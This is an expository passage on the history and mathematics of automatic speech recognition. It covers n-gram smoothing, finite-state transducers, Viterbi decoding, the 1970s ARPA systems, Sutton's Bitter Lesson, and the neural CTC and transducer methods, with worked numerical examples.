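The dictionary links words to phonemes. Without it, every word would need its own acoustic model. Renals and Hain estimate that training models for the 250,000 or more entries of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, with 50 half-second examples of each word, would take about 1,700 hours of speech, even if all words were equally common. With a dictionary, the system can recognise "stop" using what it learned about "s" and "t" from thousands of other words.

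A dictionary may list several pronunciations for a word. A toy entry for "data" in Mohri and colleagues' chapter allows two first vowels and two ways of saying the "t", giving four pronunciations, each with its own probability. Most words have only one, and the 40,000-word business-news dictionary averaged 1.056 pronunciations per word. About 2.3% of the words in the test were missing from that dictionary, so the recogniser could not recognise them.

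The dictionary contained more hand-written linguistic knowledge than any other part of the pipeline. How much of this knowledge a recogniser needs depends on how closely the language's spelling matches its pronunciation. German and Turkish spell words much more as they sound than English does, and researchers got good results in both languages with HMMs that represented letters instead of phonemes.

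### The language model

The standard language model is the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. A trigram model uses two. It estimates the probability of a word by counting in a large collection of text:

$$P(w_k \mid w_{k-2}, w_{k-1}) \approx \frac{C(w_{k-2}\, w_{k-1}\, w_k)}{C(w_{k-2}\, w_{k-1})}$$

If "please stop" occurs 200 times and "that" follows it in 20 of those cases, the estimated probability is 0.1. A trigram that never occurred in the text gets an estimate of zero, which would give any sentence containing it a probability of zero. A vocabulary of 40,000 words allows 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> trigrams, so nearly all of them never occur.

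Smoothing solves this by moving some probability from sequences in the text to sequences outside it. In the method that Slava Katz published in 1987, the model trusts high counts and reduces low ones by a factor d. For a trigram that occurred r times,

$$d = \frac{(r+1)\, n_{r+1}}{r\, n_r}$$

where n<sub>r</sub> is the number of different trigrams that occurred exactly r times. If 1,000 trigrams occurred once and 400 occurred twice, d for the single occurrences is 2 × 400 / 1,000 = 0.8. The model takes away a fifth of their probability and shares it among the trigrams with a count of zero. It ranks those by how often the last word follows the one just before it, and if that pair is missing as well, by how common the last word is.

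The model uses very little linguistics. It doesn't represent nouns, verbs or meanings, and the same counting would work on any sequence of symbols. Yet researchers found the model hard to improve on, and Renals and Hain note that it had been the state of the art for 25 years. Much of the engineers' work went into finding suitable text. For a system that transcribed meetings, a team from the European research project AMI took phrases from meeting transcripts, searched the internet for them and added the results to the training text.

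### Combining the parts in one network

Each of these parts describes speech at a different level, and the decoder has to use them all at once. Older decoders combined the parts while running, with software written for particular designs, so a decoder might accept only triphones or only trigrams. *Weighted Finite-State Transducers in Speech Recognition* (Mohri, Pereira and Riley, 2002) showed how to write every part in the same form and merge them all in advance. *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata* (Pereira and Riley, 1996) had already set out the general framework, and the slides *Weighted Transducers in Speech and Language Processing* trace the work to a search for common tools in 1993.

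The common form is the weighted finite-state transducer, a network of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight, usually the negative logarithm of a probability. A path through the network translates one string into another, and the sum of its weights is the translation's score. The dictionary becomes a transducer, L, that maps phonemes to words, and the language model becomes another, G, that leaves the words unchanged but adds weights to them.

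An operation called composition joins two transducers by feeding the output of one into the other. Each state of the result stands for a pair of states, one from each transducer. An arrow connects two pairs wherever the output symbol of an arrow in the first matches the input symbol of an arrow in the second, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Composing L with G gives a network that reads phonemes and writes word strings, with the language model's costs already included. Two further transducers, C for phonemes in context and H for HMM states, complete the chain:

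$$H \circ C \circ L \circ G$$

The resulting network contains a lot of repetition, which two other operations remove. Determinisation merges paths that begin the same way. For example, "Jim" and "Jill" can share a path for their first two phonemes, which are the same. Minimisation merges paths that end the same way. Neither operation changes which word strings the network accepts or the weights it gives them.

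The business-news system's language model had 3.9 million arrows. Composing it with the dictionary raised the number to 11.4 million, and the network down to the level of HMM states had 21.2 million. Collapsing simple chains of states and merging equivalent paths reduced this to 5.5 million. Processing time fell even more. The unoptimised network took 12.5 seconds to process each second of speech, and determinising the combination of dictionary and language model cut that to 1.2 seconds. The final network took 0.7 seconds, fast enough for live use. Mohri and colleagues measured all these times at the same accuracy, 83% of words, so the speed gain came entirely from better organisation of the network.

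Kaldi builds its networks in much the same way but handles the weights differently. This was some of the most sophisticated machinery in the pipeline, but only its application was specialised. The theory comes from the mathematics of formal languages, and researchers have used the same operations to read printed text and analyse biological sequences.

### Finding the best path

To transcribe "stop that", the decoder has to find the most probable path through the network that accounts for all 70 frames. The Viterbi algorithm, which Andrew Viterbi published in 1967 for decoding radio signals, finds this path without trying every one.

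A toy model with two states, speech and silence, shows how it works. The model has to label three frames taken from the word "stop". The first comes from the hiss of the "s", the second from the brief silent gap inside the "t", and the third from the vowel. The model starts in either state with probability 0.5. After that it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. For each frame and each state, the algorithm keeps only the most probable path that ends there:

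$$\phi_t(j) = \max_i \left\{ \phi_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij} \right\} b_j(x_t)$$

| Frame | Fit to speech | Fit to silence | Best path ending in speech | Best path ending in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("s") | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 2 (gap) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.027 |
| 3 (vowel) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.108 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.068 | 0.027 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.005 |

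Two paths lead to silence at frame 2. Switching from speech gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and staying in silence gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The algorithm keeps the path with the larger number and discards the other. This is safe because what happens later depends only on the current state, so the worse path could never overtake the better one.

At the end, speech has the higher value, and following the stored choices backwards gives speech for all three frames. A program that labelled each frame separately would have labelled the second one silence and split the word. The path speech, silence, speech has a probability of about 0.0017, roughly a fortieth of the best path's. For 70 frames, this toy model would have about 10<sup>21</sup> possible paths, but the algorithm would extend only 276.

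A real network has millions of states, so even the Viterbi algorithm needs a shortcut. In beam search, which dates from the 1970s, the decoder drops every path whose probability falls too far below the current best path's. If the limit were a factor of five, the toy model would drop silence after the first frame, where it is eight times less probable than the best path, and still find the right answer. But a path that starts badly may turn out to be the best, so a narrow beam causes some errors. The business-news system could reach 85.3% accuracy with a very wide beam, but Mohri and colleagues measured its speed at 83% accuracy. Every large-vocabulary decoder traded some accuracy for speed in this way.

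### Lattices and repeated passes

A decoder can also keep the runners-up in a lattice, a graph in which each arrow is a word with its start time, end time and scores. For the example, the lattice might contain "stop that", "stopped at" and "stop at", with shared words stored only once. Lattices came into use around 1990, along with systems that processed each recording several times.

The lattice makes it practical to use models that would be too slow for a full search. In another business-news system that Mohri and colleagues built, the first pass used a simple acoustic model and a language model that predicted each word from only the one before it. The second pass searched only the resulting lattice, so it could use three times as many Gaussians per state and a language model with 40 million arrows that predicted each word from the previous five. After optimisation, this pass took 0.02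 seconds per second of speech, excluding the time to build the networks.

One elaborate pipeline, the AMI team's 2006 system for transcribing meetings, cancelled echoes, divided the recordings into utterances and then made four recognition passes with different features and models, some of which adapted to the output of others. According to Renals and Hain, the word error rate of the first pass was almost twice that of the last, and most of the improvement came in the second pass, when the system adjusted to each speaker.

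### Adapting to the speaker and learning from mistakes

Speaker adaptation reduces the gap between a recogniser trained on many people and one trained on the person talking. Vocal tract length normalisation uses a physical fact. Shorter vocal tracts shift the spectrum upwards, so the system stretches or squeezes the frequency scale by one number per speaker. A more general method, developed between 1995 and 1998, applies a linear transformation to the features:

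$$x' = A x + b$$

With 39 features, A and b contain 1,560 numbers. The system chooses the values that make the speaker's recordings most probable under the existing model. It needs only a few sentences of speech, because a single transformation corrects every sound at once, including sounds the speaker has not yet made. It can use its own first transcript as a guide. Errors in that transcript do less damage than one might expect, because wrong words often contain many of the right phonemes.

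In Povey and colleagues' tests with Kaldi, using such transformations in both training and recognition cut the WER by more than a fifth, from 12.2% to 9.6% on the 1992 test set and from 17.7% to 13.7% on a 1993 test set.

Discriminative training changes the goal of learning. Expectation-maximisation makes the recordings as probable as possible given the correct transcripts, but it ignores the possibility that a wrong transcript might fit even better. One discriminative method maximises the probability of the correct words W relative to all their rivals W′:

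$$\sum_{\text{recordings}} \log \frac{P(X \mid W)\,P(W)}{\sum_{W'} P(X \mid W')\,P(W')}$$

To find the rivals, the system first has to recognise its entire training set, and lattices store the results compactly. A later version of the training, minimum phone error, counts the wrong phonemes in each rival. According to Renals and Hain, discriminative training typically reduces errors by 10 to 20%. Povey and colleagues were still adding discriminative training and lattices to Kaldi in 2011, but other systems had used both for years.

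The history of this method supports Hanson's view that details matter more than overall design. Researchers proposed the idea in the late 1980s, and the first large-vocabulary trial, in 1997, brought only modest gains. The gains became much larger after Daniel Povey, later the lead author of the Kaldi paper, kept the original principle but rescaled the scores and used the older estimates to stabilise the updates.

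### How much was designed and how much was learned?

Nearly all the parameters in the 2010 pipeline were learned. The business-news recogniser had millions of learned numbers in its acoustic and language models, compared with 40,000 hand-made dictionary entries and a few dozen choices in the front end. But people decided what each part could learn, and they mostly trained the parts separately. For example, they trained the language model without any audio, and ordinary training did not adjust the mel scale to reduce errors.

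Several parts also existed only to compensate for weaknesses in others. The cosine transform suits the Gaussians, while the rates of change and the scaling of the language model compensate for the HMM's false assumption that frames are independent. This counts against the strong claim that every good recogniser must contain the same machinery, since a system without HMMs would not need these corrections. The dates do fit the claim that the machinery took decades to develop.

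| Part | Main dates | Designed by people | Learned from data | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | 1980–1990 | Frames, mel bands, logarithm, cosine transform, rates of change | Averages used to correct for the microphone; in some systems, a final projection | Almost all designed |
| HMMs with Gaussian mixtures | 1970s–1980s | Phoneme list, three states in order, bell curves | All means, spreads, weights and transition probabilities | Form designed, values learned |
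| Phonemes in context | 1991–1994 | Triphones, tree method, often the questions | Choice of questions, groups of shared states | Mostly learned |
| Dictionary | 1970s onwards | Words and their pronunciations | In some systems, probabilities of alternatives | Almost all designed |
| n-gram language model | 1970s–1987 | Number of previous words, smoothing formula | All word probabilities | Almost all learned |
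| Transducer network | 1993–2002 | Composition, determinisation, minimisation | Only the weights, which come from the other parts | Designed |
| Viterbi and beam search | 1967–1970s | The whole procedure | Nothing, though engineers tuned the beam by experiment | Designed |
| Lattices and repeated passes | About 1990 onwards | Order of the passes, choice of models | Scores from the other parts | Designed |
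| Speaker adaptation | 1994–1998 | Type of transformation | Its values for each speaker | Mostly learned |
| Discriminative training | Late 1980s–2003 | Goal of training, scaling and smoothing | Improved values for the acoustic model | Method designed, values learned |

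## What did the earlier contest between linguistic rules and statistics show?

Speech recognisers built before the engineered pipeline relied far more than it did on rules that people wrote from their knowledge of speech and grammar, and far less on numbers learned from recordings. Some writers therefore see the pipeline as an early victory for general methods, and expect such methods to replace its remaining hand-made parts too. The best known of these writers is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. His account of speech recognition starts with a competition in the 1970s, but the winning system was not quite the kind he describes.

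### The ARPA project of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended a five-year programme to build machines that understood connected speech. ARPA, soon renamed DARPA, funded the programme, with a budget that Myers (2021) puts at $15 million. The group wanted designers to use many more sources of knowledge. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, the group listed six levels of knowledge, from the acoustic signal up to meaning, and people at the time thought the higher levels might need breakthroughs in AI.

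The project set unusually definite targets to meet by 1976. A system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use at most about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The project counted only semantic errors, so a sentence could be correct even if the recogniser got a word wrong. For example, a spoken request for a list of papers counted as correct if the recogniser got a small word wrong but still produced the right database query.

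Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon, came close to the study group's idea of how such a machine should work. Its designers wrote a separate program for each kind of knowledge. One classified short stretches of sound, another proposed words, and another checked which words the grammar allowed next. The programs communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard, where each recorded its hypotheses with a rating. A scheduler chose the most promising hypothesis to work on.

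*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) follows the sentence "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through this process. Late in the search, the system was still testing extensions of the wrong phrase "are you". The grammar predicted three next words. After comparing them with the sound, the system rejected "usually" but kept "regularly" and "always" with poor ratings. Three steps later it had no promising extensions left and accepted the correct sentence. The system was weakest at the lowest level. From sound alone, it proposed only about 75% of the words spoken, and it ranked a correct word between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 wrong words for the same stretch of sound.

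HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had a similar overall structure and answered questions about travel plans. The System Development Corporation (SDC) built a third system to retrieve data. A fourth group, at the Stanford Research Institute, never ran its system on real speech with a large vocabulary.

Carnegie Mellon's other entry, Harpy, was much simpler to run. Before Harpy was used, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of all 1,011 words and rules for how sounds change where words meet into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Every path through the network was a permitted way of saying a permitted sentence. Building it took 13 hours on a large computer of the time. To recognise a sentence, Harpy used beam search to look for the path that best matched the sound, typically comparing only about 3% of the nodes with the sound.

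| System | Test | Average number of words the grammar allowed next | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, gives Harpy's accuracy as 91% of sentences. This is lower than the 95% in the table, presumably because the committee counted any sentence with a wrong word as an error.

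The table is a poor guide to how good the other designs were. HWIM had to choose among about six times as many words at each point as Harpy did, and it was not tuned to individual speakers. Erman and colleagues consider only Harpy and Hearsay-II directly comparable, because both worked on the same task and the same test data. Even that comparison involves a small sample, since a 9% error rate on 22 sentences is only two sentences. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (Reddy, 1977) reports a 16% error rate for Hearsay-II with the simpler grammar, on about 100 sentences from its training data.

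Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, offer three reasons for Harpy's lead. Its compiled network let it search with little computation, so it could follow weak-looking paths for longer and seldom discarded the right one. It had better rules for the changes at word boundaries. Its builders had also tested and tuned it far more, partly because each test took so little computation. Only the first reason is about search, and the second is about linguistic knowledge.

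### Dragon and the IBM group

Carnegie Mellon had a statistical system, Dragon, but it did not take part in the final comparison. James Baker, a doctoral student, built it under the same ARPA contract that paid for Hearsay-II. Dragon represented every kind of knowledge in one form, as a hidden Markov model, so that two short equations could describe the whole recognition process (Baker, 1975, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*). It never discarded a path, so it effectively searched all sentences in the grammar, with all their pronunciations and possible timings, and returned the best.

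Baker tested his Markov model on five small tasks with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 83% of the 578 words right, and 49% of the sentences. Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, had a word error rate of 45% on what appears to be the same material, and got 31% of the sentences right. This was the closest thing in those years to a direct contest between separate expert programs and a Markov model, and the Markov model won. But it ran five to ten times more slowly than Hearsay-I. By Baker's formula, the largest task took nearly three minutes of computing for each second of speech. Hearsay-I also did much better where its builders had prepared it carefully. In a chess task, it used the board position to reject senseless moves, and its word error rate fell to 7%.

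The other statistical effort, led by Frederick Jelinek at IBM, was outside the ARPA project. Erman and colleagues mention it only in a footnote because its aim was different. The ARPA teams relied on a narrow task and a strict grammar to rule out most sentences in advance, while IBM wanted to transcribe speech with few such constraints. IBM's system chose the most probable word string, as later pipelines did.

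Jelinek is supposed to have summed up the approach in a remark about linguists, but its wording is uncertain because neither source for it here is a transcript. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) quotes an unnamed IBM researcher as saying "Every time I fire a linguist my system improves." *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history by KubeDojo, has a version that starts "Whenever I fire a linguist" and places it at a talk in December 1988. The remark also exaggerates what IBM did, at least in the early years, when the group put linguistic knowledge into statistical form and did not discard it. According to Baker, who joined the group as he finished his thesis, its recogniser contained a dictionary of phonemes and phonological rules with probabilities attached.

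Many linguists and AI researchers doubted that this could work. Linguists knew that no finite network of states can generate all the sentences of a natural language, and a Markov model is such a network with probabilities added. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which Baker and Reddy wrote with Xuedong Huang of Microsoft, replies that the model is an approximation rather than a theory of what language is. Designers can improve the approximation by adding states that record whatever matters from earlier in the sentence. The objection was therefore correct about grammar but did not show that the recognisers would fail.

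### Sutton's bitter lesson and the 1970s

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of more computing have proved the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. During one research project, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, the available computing grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. Sutton identifies search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computing. He says built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge can make it harder to use methods that would scale.

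Speech recognition is one of four examples in Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", along with chess, Go and computer vision. By Sutton's account, some entrants in DARPA's competition used special methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used newer statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, that did much more computation, and the statistical methods won. He sees deep learning as the latest step in the same direction, and calls attempts to build in researchers' own ideas about thinking "a colossal waste of researcher's time".

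This is mostly wrong as a description of the 1976 competition. Harpy won, and people had written its grammar and word-boundary rules by hand. At a typical point, the grammar excluded about 97% of the vocabulary. Bruce Lowerre, who designed Harpy for his doctorate, describes comparing the design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). He kept Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Harpy still used some learning, since semi-automatic methods derived its pronunciations and sound templates from training recordings. It also did less computation than any of its rivals, a third as much as Hearsay-II and about an eighteenth as much as HWIM.

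Harpy shared Dragon's architecture but not its statistics, though Sutton could reply that it still belongs on the statistical side. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* groups Harpy with Dragon and with Sphinx, a later HMM system, and says that all of them treated each level of knowledge as a hidden Markov process. This appears to conflict with Reddy's 1977 statement that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a Markov model in which every permitted step is equally likely would rank paths much as Harpy did. But such a model would include nothing learned about which words people tend to say.

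Reddy drew nearly the opposite lesson from the project at the time. He called it one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

Much of Sutton's argument still holds if the contest is moved to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon tried both approaches to recognising speakers the system had never heard. In one, experts identified features of speech that stay the same from person to person. The other was Sphinx, which learned from recordings of many speakers. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* (1989) describes Sphinx as the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately with a large vocabulary and any speaker. It also calls Sphinx a statistical learning system "that utilized human knowledge", so learning alone did not account for its success.

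The evidence supports Sutton's point about cheaper computing even more strongly. Dragon was too slow in 1975, but its method needed only faster machines. Critics of Harpy worried that its network would become impossibly large for a richer language. Erman and colleagues reported the reply that memory and processing were getting cheaper. This turned out to be right, and the business-news recogniser described earlier searched a network with 5.5 million arrows. Hearsay-II's elaborate scheduling helped it cope with scarce computing, and became less useful as computing got cheaper.

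The "waste" is harder to find, because beam search, the compiled network and the pronunciation graphs all came out of the ARPA project, and recognisers were still using descendants of them 35 years later. The hand-written grammar disappeared, replaced by word counts, and so did the practice of having separate programs make separate decisions. Sutton is right that learned content replaced hand-written content, but engineers kept much of the structure that held it.

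### What the linguists could learn, and what they could still offer

Huckvale (1996), in *Learning from the experience of building automatic speech recognition systems*, tried to explain to fellow linguists why engineers with so little linguistics had done so well. His best evidence is a comparison of two recognisers. The first, which relied on linguistic rules, identified about 70% of speech segments correctly from the sound. It passed a set of alternatives to a dictionary component, which passed words to a grammar component. Fewer than 15% of the segments in the final word sequences were correct, because the dictionary and grammar components had removed the right answers. A modern statistical system also identified about 70% from sound alone, but 97% when it could use the dictionary and word order while identifying the segments.

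Both systems had knowledge of words and word order, so having that knowledge cannot explain the difference. Huckvale's explanation is that the statistical system postponed its decisions, so an early mistake could not become permanent, and expressed everything as a probability, so it could weigh a poor match in the sound against an unlikely word. A rule-based parser has no such common scale. Parsers of the time gave an acceptable structure to only about 60% of newspaper sentences, and a single wrong rejection could ruin a correct transcription. An n-gram model is crude but can score any sentence, and Huckvale called such systems "comprehensively mediocre", partly as praise.

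Huckvale differed from Sutton in attributing the gain mainly to a better way of combining evidence, although more computing had made the joint search possible. He therefore expected linguistics to be useful again once linguists put it into the same probabilistic form. He suggested a phonology that would estimate how likely each pronunciation of a word is, and a semantics that would estimate how likely a sentence is to make sense without working out what it means. He also admitted that his own attempts at a model without phoneme-like segments had failed to match the standard one, because the model made decisions too early and gave poor probabilities.

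Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold dictation software from the 1980s, also defended built-in knowledge. In his chapter of *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a book about the computer in the film *2001*, he argued that a recogniser needs knowledge at many levels. The statistical pipeline had several levels, so his argument is compatible with using statistics. It leaves open whether people have to supply the levels or a learner could find them itself.

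### The plateau

By 2010 some observers thought that the statistical approach had stopped making progress too. Fortner, a journalist, wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80% on conversation, compared with up to 98% for people. He agreed with Sutton that faster computers and more digital text had driven the earlier progress. The text available had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion-word collection from Google in 2006. But he thought that more of either no longer made any difference. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and a group of leading researchers had called for work on how people understand speech. Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end, and that recognising speech would first require artificial intelligence.

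Critics pointed out that the plotted curve for Switchboard ended in 2002, rather than staying flat for years. Fortner names 2002 as the last year in which the US standards institute NIST benchmarked conversational speech, so his chart could not show what happened after that. For the later years he mainly cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon who checked again in 2006 and found no change. But Gales and Young's 2007 review of the field described a decade of steady progress. The essay also mixes different tasks. It moves from dictation products of the 1980s to an error rate of 90% in 1993. That rate can only refer to conversation, because the best recognisers of the mid-1990s got more than nine in ten words right when people read aloud.

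Still, an error rate of about 20% on conversation after 30 years of work was a problem, and Fortner's diagnosis of it could be tested. If he was right, a system with far more data and computing but no new understanding of language should have stayed near 80% accuracy, and the next large gain should have come from machines that could handle grammar and meaning. Huckvale's view implied that gains would come from better linguistic models in probabilistic form. He also thought that fine acoustic detail was useless to a recogniser, because 1,000 measurements per frame would mean estimating a million correlations for every speech sound, and there was not enough recorded speech in the world for that.

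Sutton's principle implies that accuracy would start rising again when someone found a method that could use more computing, and that this method would have fewer hand-made parts than the pipeline. But he published it only in 2019, after neural networks had already cut the error rates, so he explained that first improvement rather than predicting it. The claim that a general learner must spend decades rediscovering the engineering implies instead that a network without a dictionary, a separate language model or phoneme labels should have remained far behind the pipeline for a long time, however much computing its builders had.

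## How can one network turn sound into text?

Neural networks took over the pipeline's work in stages. The first design to succeed replaced only the Gaussian mixtures in the acoustic model. Later designs dropped HMMs and phonemes, and one had no rule for matching sounds to letters. All these designs kept some built-in assumptions about time, however, and engineers later restored a few that earlier researchers had removed.

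### The hybrid system

A hybrid system is an engineered pipeline with a neural network as its acoustic model. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) described the design in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, on behalf of four research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Google's network took 440 numbers as input, 40 log-mel energies from each of eleven neighbouring frames. Four layers of 2,560 units followed, and the output layer gave a probability for each of 7,969 shared triphone states. The network therefore had about 41 million weights, half of them connecting to the output layer.

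A single Gaussian that represented all the correlations among 440 inputs would need 97,020 variances and covariances. This problem had led Huckvale to dismiss fine acoustic detail. A network avoids it because all the states share the same hidden layers, so each weight in those layers can learn from much of the training data. A network also does not need uncorrelated features, so engineers could drop the cosine transform that turns log-mel energies into MFCCs.

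The network's output has to be converted before an HMM can use it. The network estimates how probable each state is given the sound, while the HMM needs to know how probable the sound is given the state. By Bayes' rule, the second is proportional to the first divided by how common the state is:

$$P(x_t \mid s) \propto \frac{P(s \mid x_t)}{P(s)}$$

Suppose silence fills 40% of all frames and one state of "s" fills 0.5%. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and the "s" state 0.1, dividing each probability by that state's share of frames gives scores of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 and 0.1 / 0.005 = 20. The division stops the recogniser from favouring silence merely because silence is common.

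The HMMs, triphone states, dictionary, language model and decoder all stayed in the pipeline. The network also depended on the Gaussians it replaced, because training it required the correct state for every frame. Researchers got these labels by using an older Gaussian recogniser to align each recording with its transcript. In one project that Hinton and colleagues review, a more accurate Gaussian recogniser produced better labels, which led to a better network.

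The hybrid system made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard than a pipeline with Gaussians.

### More frames than letters

"Stop that" lasts 70 frames in the earlier example and has nine characters, counting the space. The transcript gives the order of the characters but not their timing. Training a network the usual way requires a correct answer for every frame, but nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. Often no correct marking exists, because some letters, such as the "k" in "know", have no sound of their own.

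*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced a loss that needs only the transcript. The method, CTC, was designed for a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries information from one to the next. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank, an extra symbol meaning that no letter is being output.

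A path assigns one symbol to each frame. Two steps turn a path into text. The first merges adjacent repeated symbols, and the second deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "ss-tt-oo-p" becomes "stop". Double letters need a blank between them, so "hel-lo" becomes "hello", but "hello" becomes "helo".

Many paths give the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. If y<sub>t</sub>(k) is the probability of symbol k at frame t, the probability of a text W is

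$$P(W \mid X) = \sum_{\text{paths that collapse to } W} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} y_t(\text{symbol at } t)$$

In a recording of three frames, the network might give "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 at every frame. There are then eight possible paths.

| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | a |
| a a – | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 | a |
| – a a | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 | a |
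| a – – | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 | a |
| – a – | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096 | a |
| – – a | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 | a |
| a – a | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 | aa |
| – – – | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 | (nothing) |

Six paths give "a", with a total probability of 0.792. The path "a, blank, a" doesn't count because it collapses to "aa". If the transcript is "a", the loss is −ln 0.792, or about 0.23. Training lowers the loss by raising the total, so the network can place the letter at any frame.

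The total probability can differ a lot from the probability of the best single path. If the two probabilities were swapped, the most probable path would be three blanks, at 0.216, but "a" would still have a total of 0.688.

### Adding up the paths

Listing the paths is possible only for toy examples. "Stop that" has nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them. Graves and colleagues therefore used dynamic programming, which builds up the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. They put a blank before, between and after the letters of the transcript, which makes three positions for "a": blank, "a", blank. For each frame and each position, the program stores the total probability of all partial paths that have reached that point:

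$$\alpha_t(s) = \big[\alpha_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-2)\big]\; y_t(s)$$

A path can stay at its position, move on by one, or skip a blank between two different letters. The third term applies only to skips, so the toy example doesn't use it.

| Frame | Blank before "a" | "a" | Blank after "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.6 | (0.6 + 0) × 0.4 = 0.24 |
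| 3 | 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 | (0.16 + 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.456 | (0.6 + 0.24) × 0.4 = 0.336 |

A finished path ends either on the letter or on the blank after it, so the program adds the probabilities of the two endings and gets 0.456 + 0.336 = 0.792, as before. For "stop that", it stores one number for each of 19 positions at each of 70 frames, or 1,330 numbers in total.

This is very close to the forward algorithm, which the pipeline used to add up all the paths through an HMM, and Graves and colleagues point out the similarity. One can think of CTC as an HMM with one state per letter, optional blank states in between and no learned probabilities for moving between states. The main difference is that an HMM scores each frame separately, whereas CTC's scores come from a network that may have read the whole recording.

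CTC training also resembles expectation-maximisation, which the pipeline uses to work out which state produced which frame. Gradient descent on the CTC loss moves each output towards the share of the total probability that comes from paths with that symbol at that frame. In the example, the share for "a" is 0.6 / 0.792, or 0.76, in the middle frame and 0.58 in the other two. The network gave 0.6 everywhere, so training raises the middle frame and slightly lowers the others. Graves and colleagues found that trained networks go much further, producing a short spike for each symbol and blanks in between.

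CTC removed the need for frame labels, triphones and three-state models. If its symbols are letters, it can also work without phonemes and a dictionary. Graves and colleagues state that CTC beat a hybrid system without any task-specific knowledge, but this first experiment used MFCCs as input and a set of 61 phonemes as output, both of which came from decades of speech research. The statement is fair as a description of the training method, which uses no knowledge of speech except that symbols come in the same order as their sounds.

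The method assumes that, once the network has read the recording, the choice of symbol at one frame doesn't affect the choice at any other. Suppose half the training transcripts spell a phrase "grey colour" and half "gray color", regardless of the speaker's accent. The network can learn that each spelling of each word has a probability of one half, but it must then give "gray colour" the same probability as the two consistent versions.

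### The transducer

Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this assumption by adding a second network. One network reads the sound, as in CTC. The other, the prediction network, reads the text written so far. At frame t, after u letters, the two outputs f and g are added to give the probability of the next symbol k:

$$P(k \mid t, u) = \frac{\exp(f_t^k + g_u^k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(f_t^{k'} + g_u^{k'})}$$

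After "gray", the prediction network can now make the "u" of "colour" less likely. In an example from Graves, the recogniser has reached the vowel of "should". The network that reads the sound favours "o", "u" and "l" about equally, presumably because together they spell that vowel. The prediction network strongly favours "o", so the combined system writes "o".

The blank has a slightly different job here. It moves the recogniser on to the next frame, while a letter extends the text without using up a frame. One frame can therefore produce several letters, and Graves shows common groups such as "th" coming out together. Every alignment is a route through a grid of frames and letters, with two ways to reach most points:

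$$\alpha(t,u) = \alpha(t-1,u)\,P(\text{blank} \mid t-1,u) + \alpha(t,u-1)\,P(w_u \mid t,u-1)$$

where w<sub>u</sub> is letter u of the transcript. The grid for "stop that" has 700 points.

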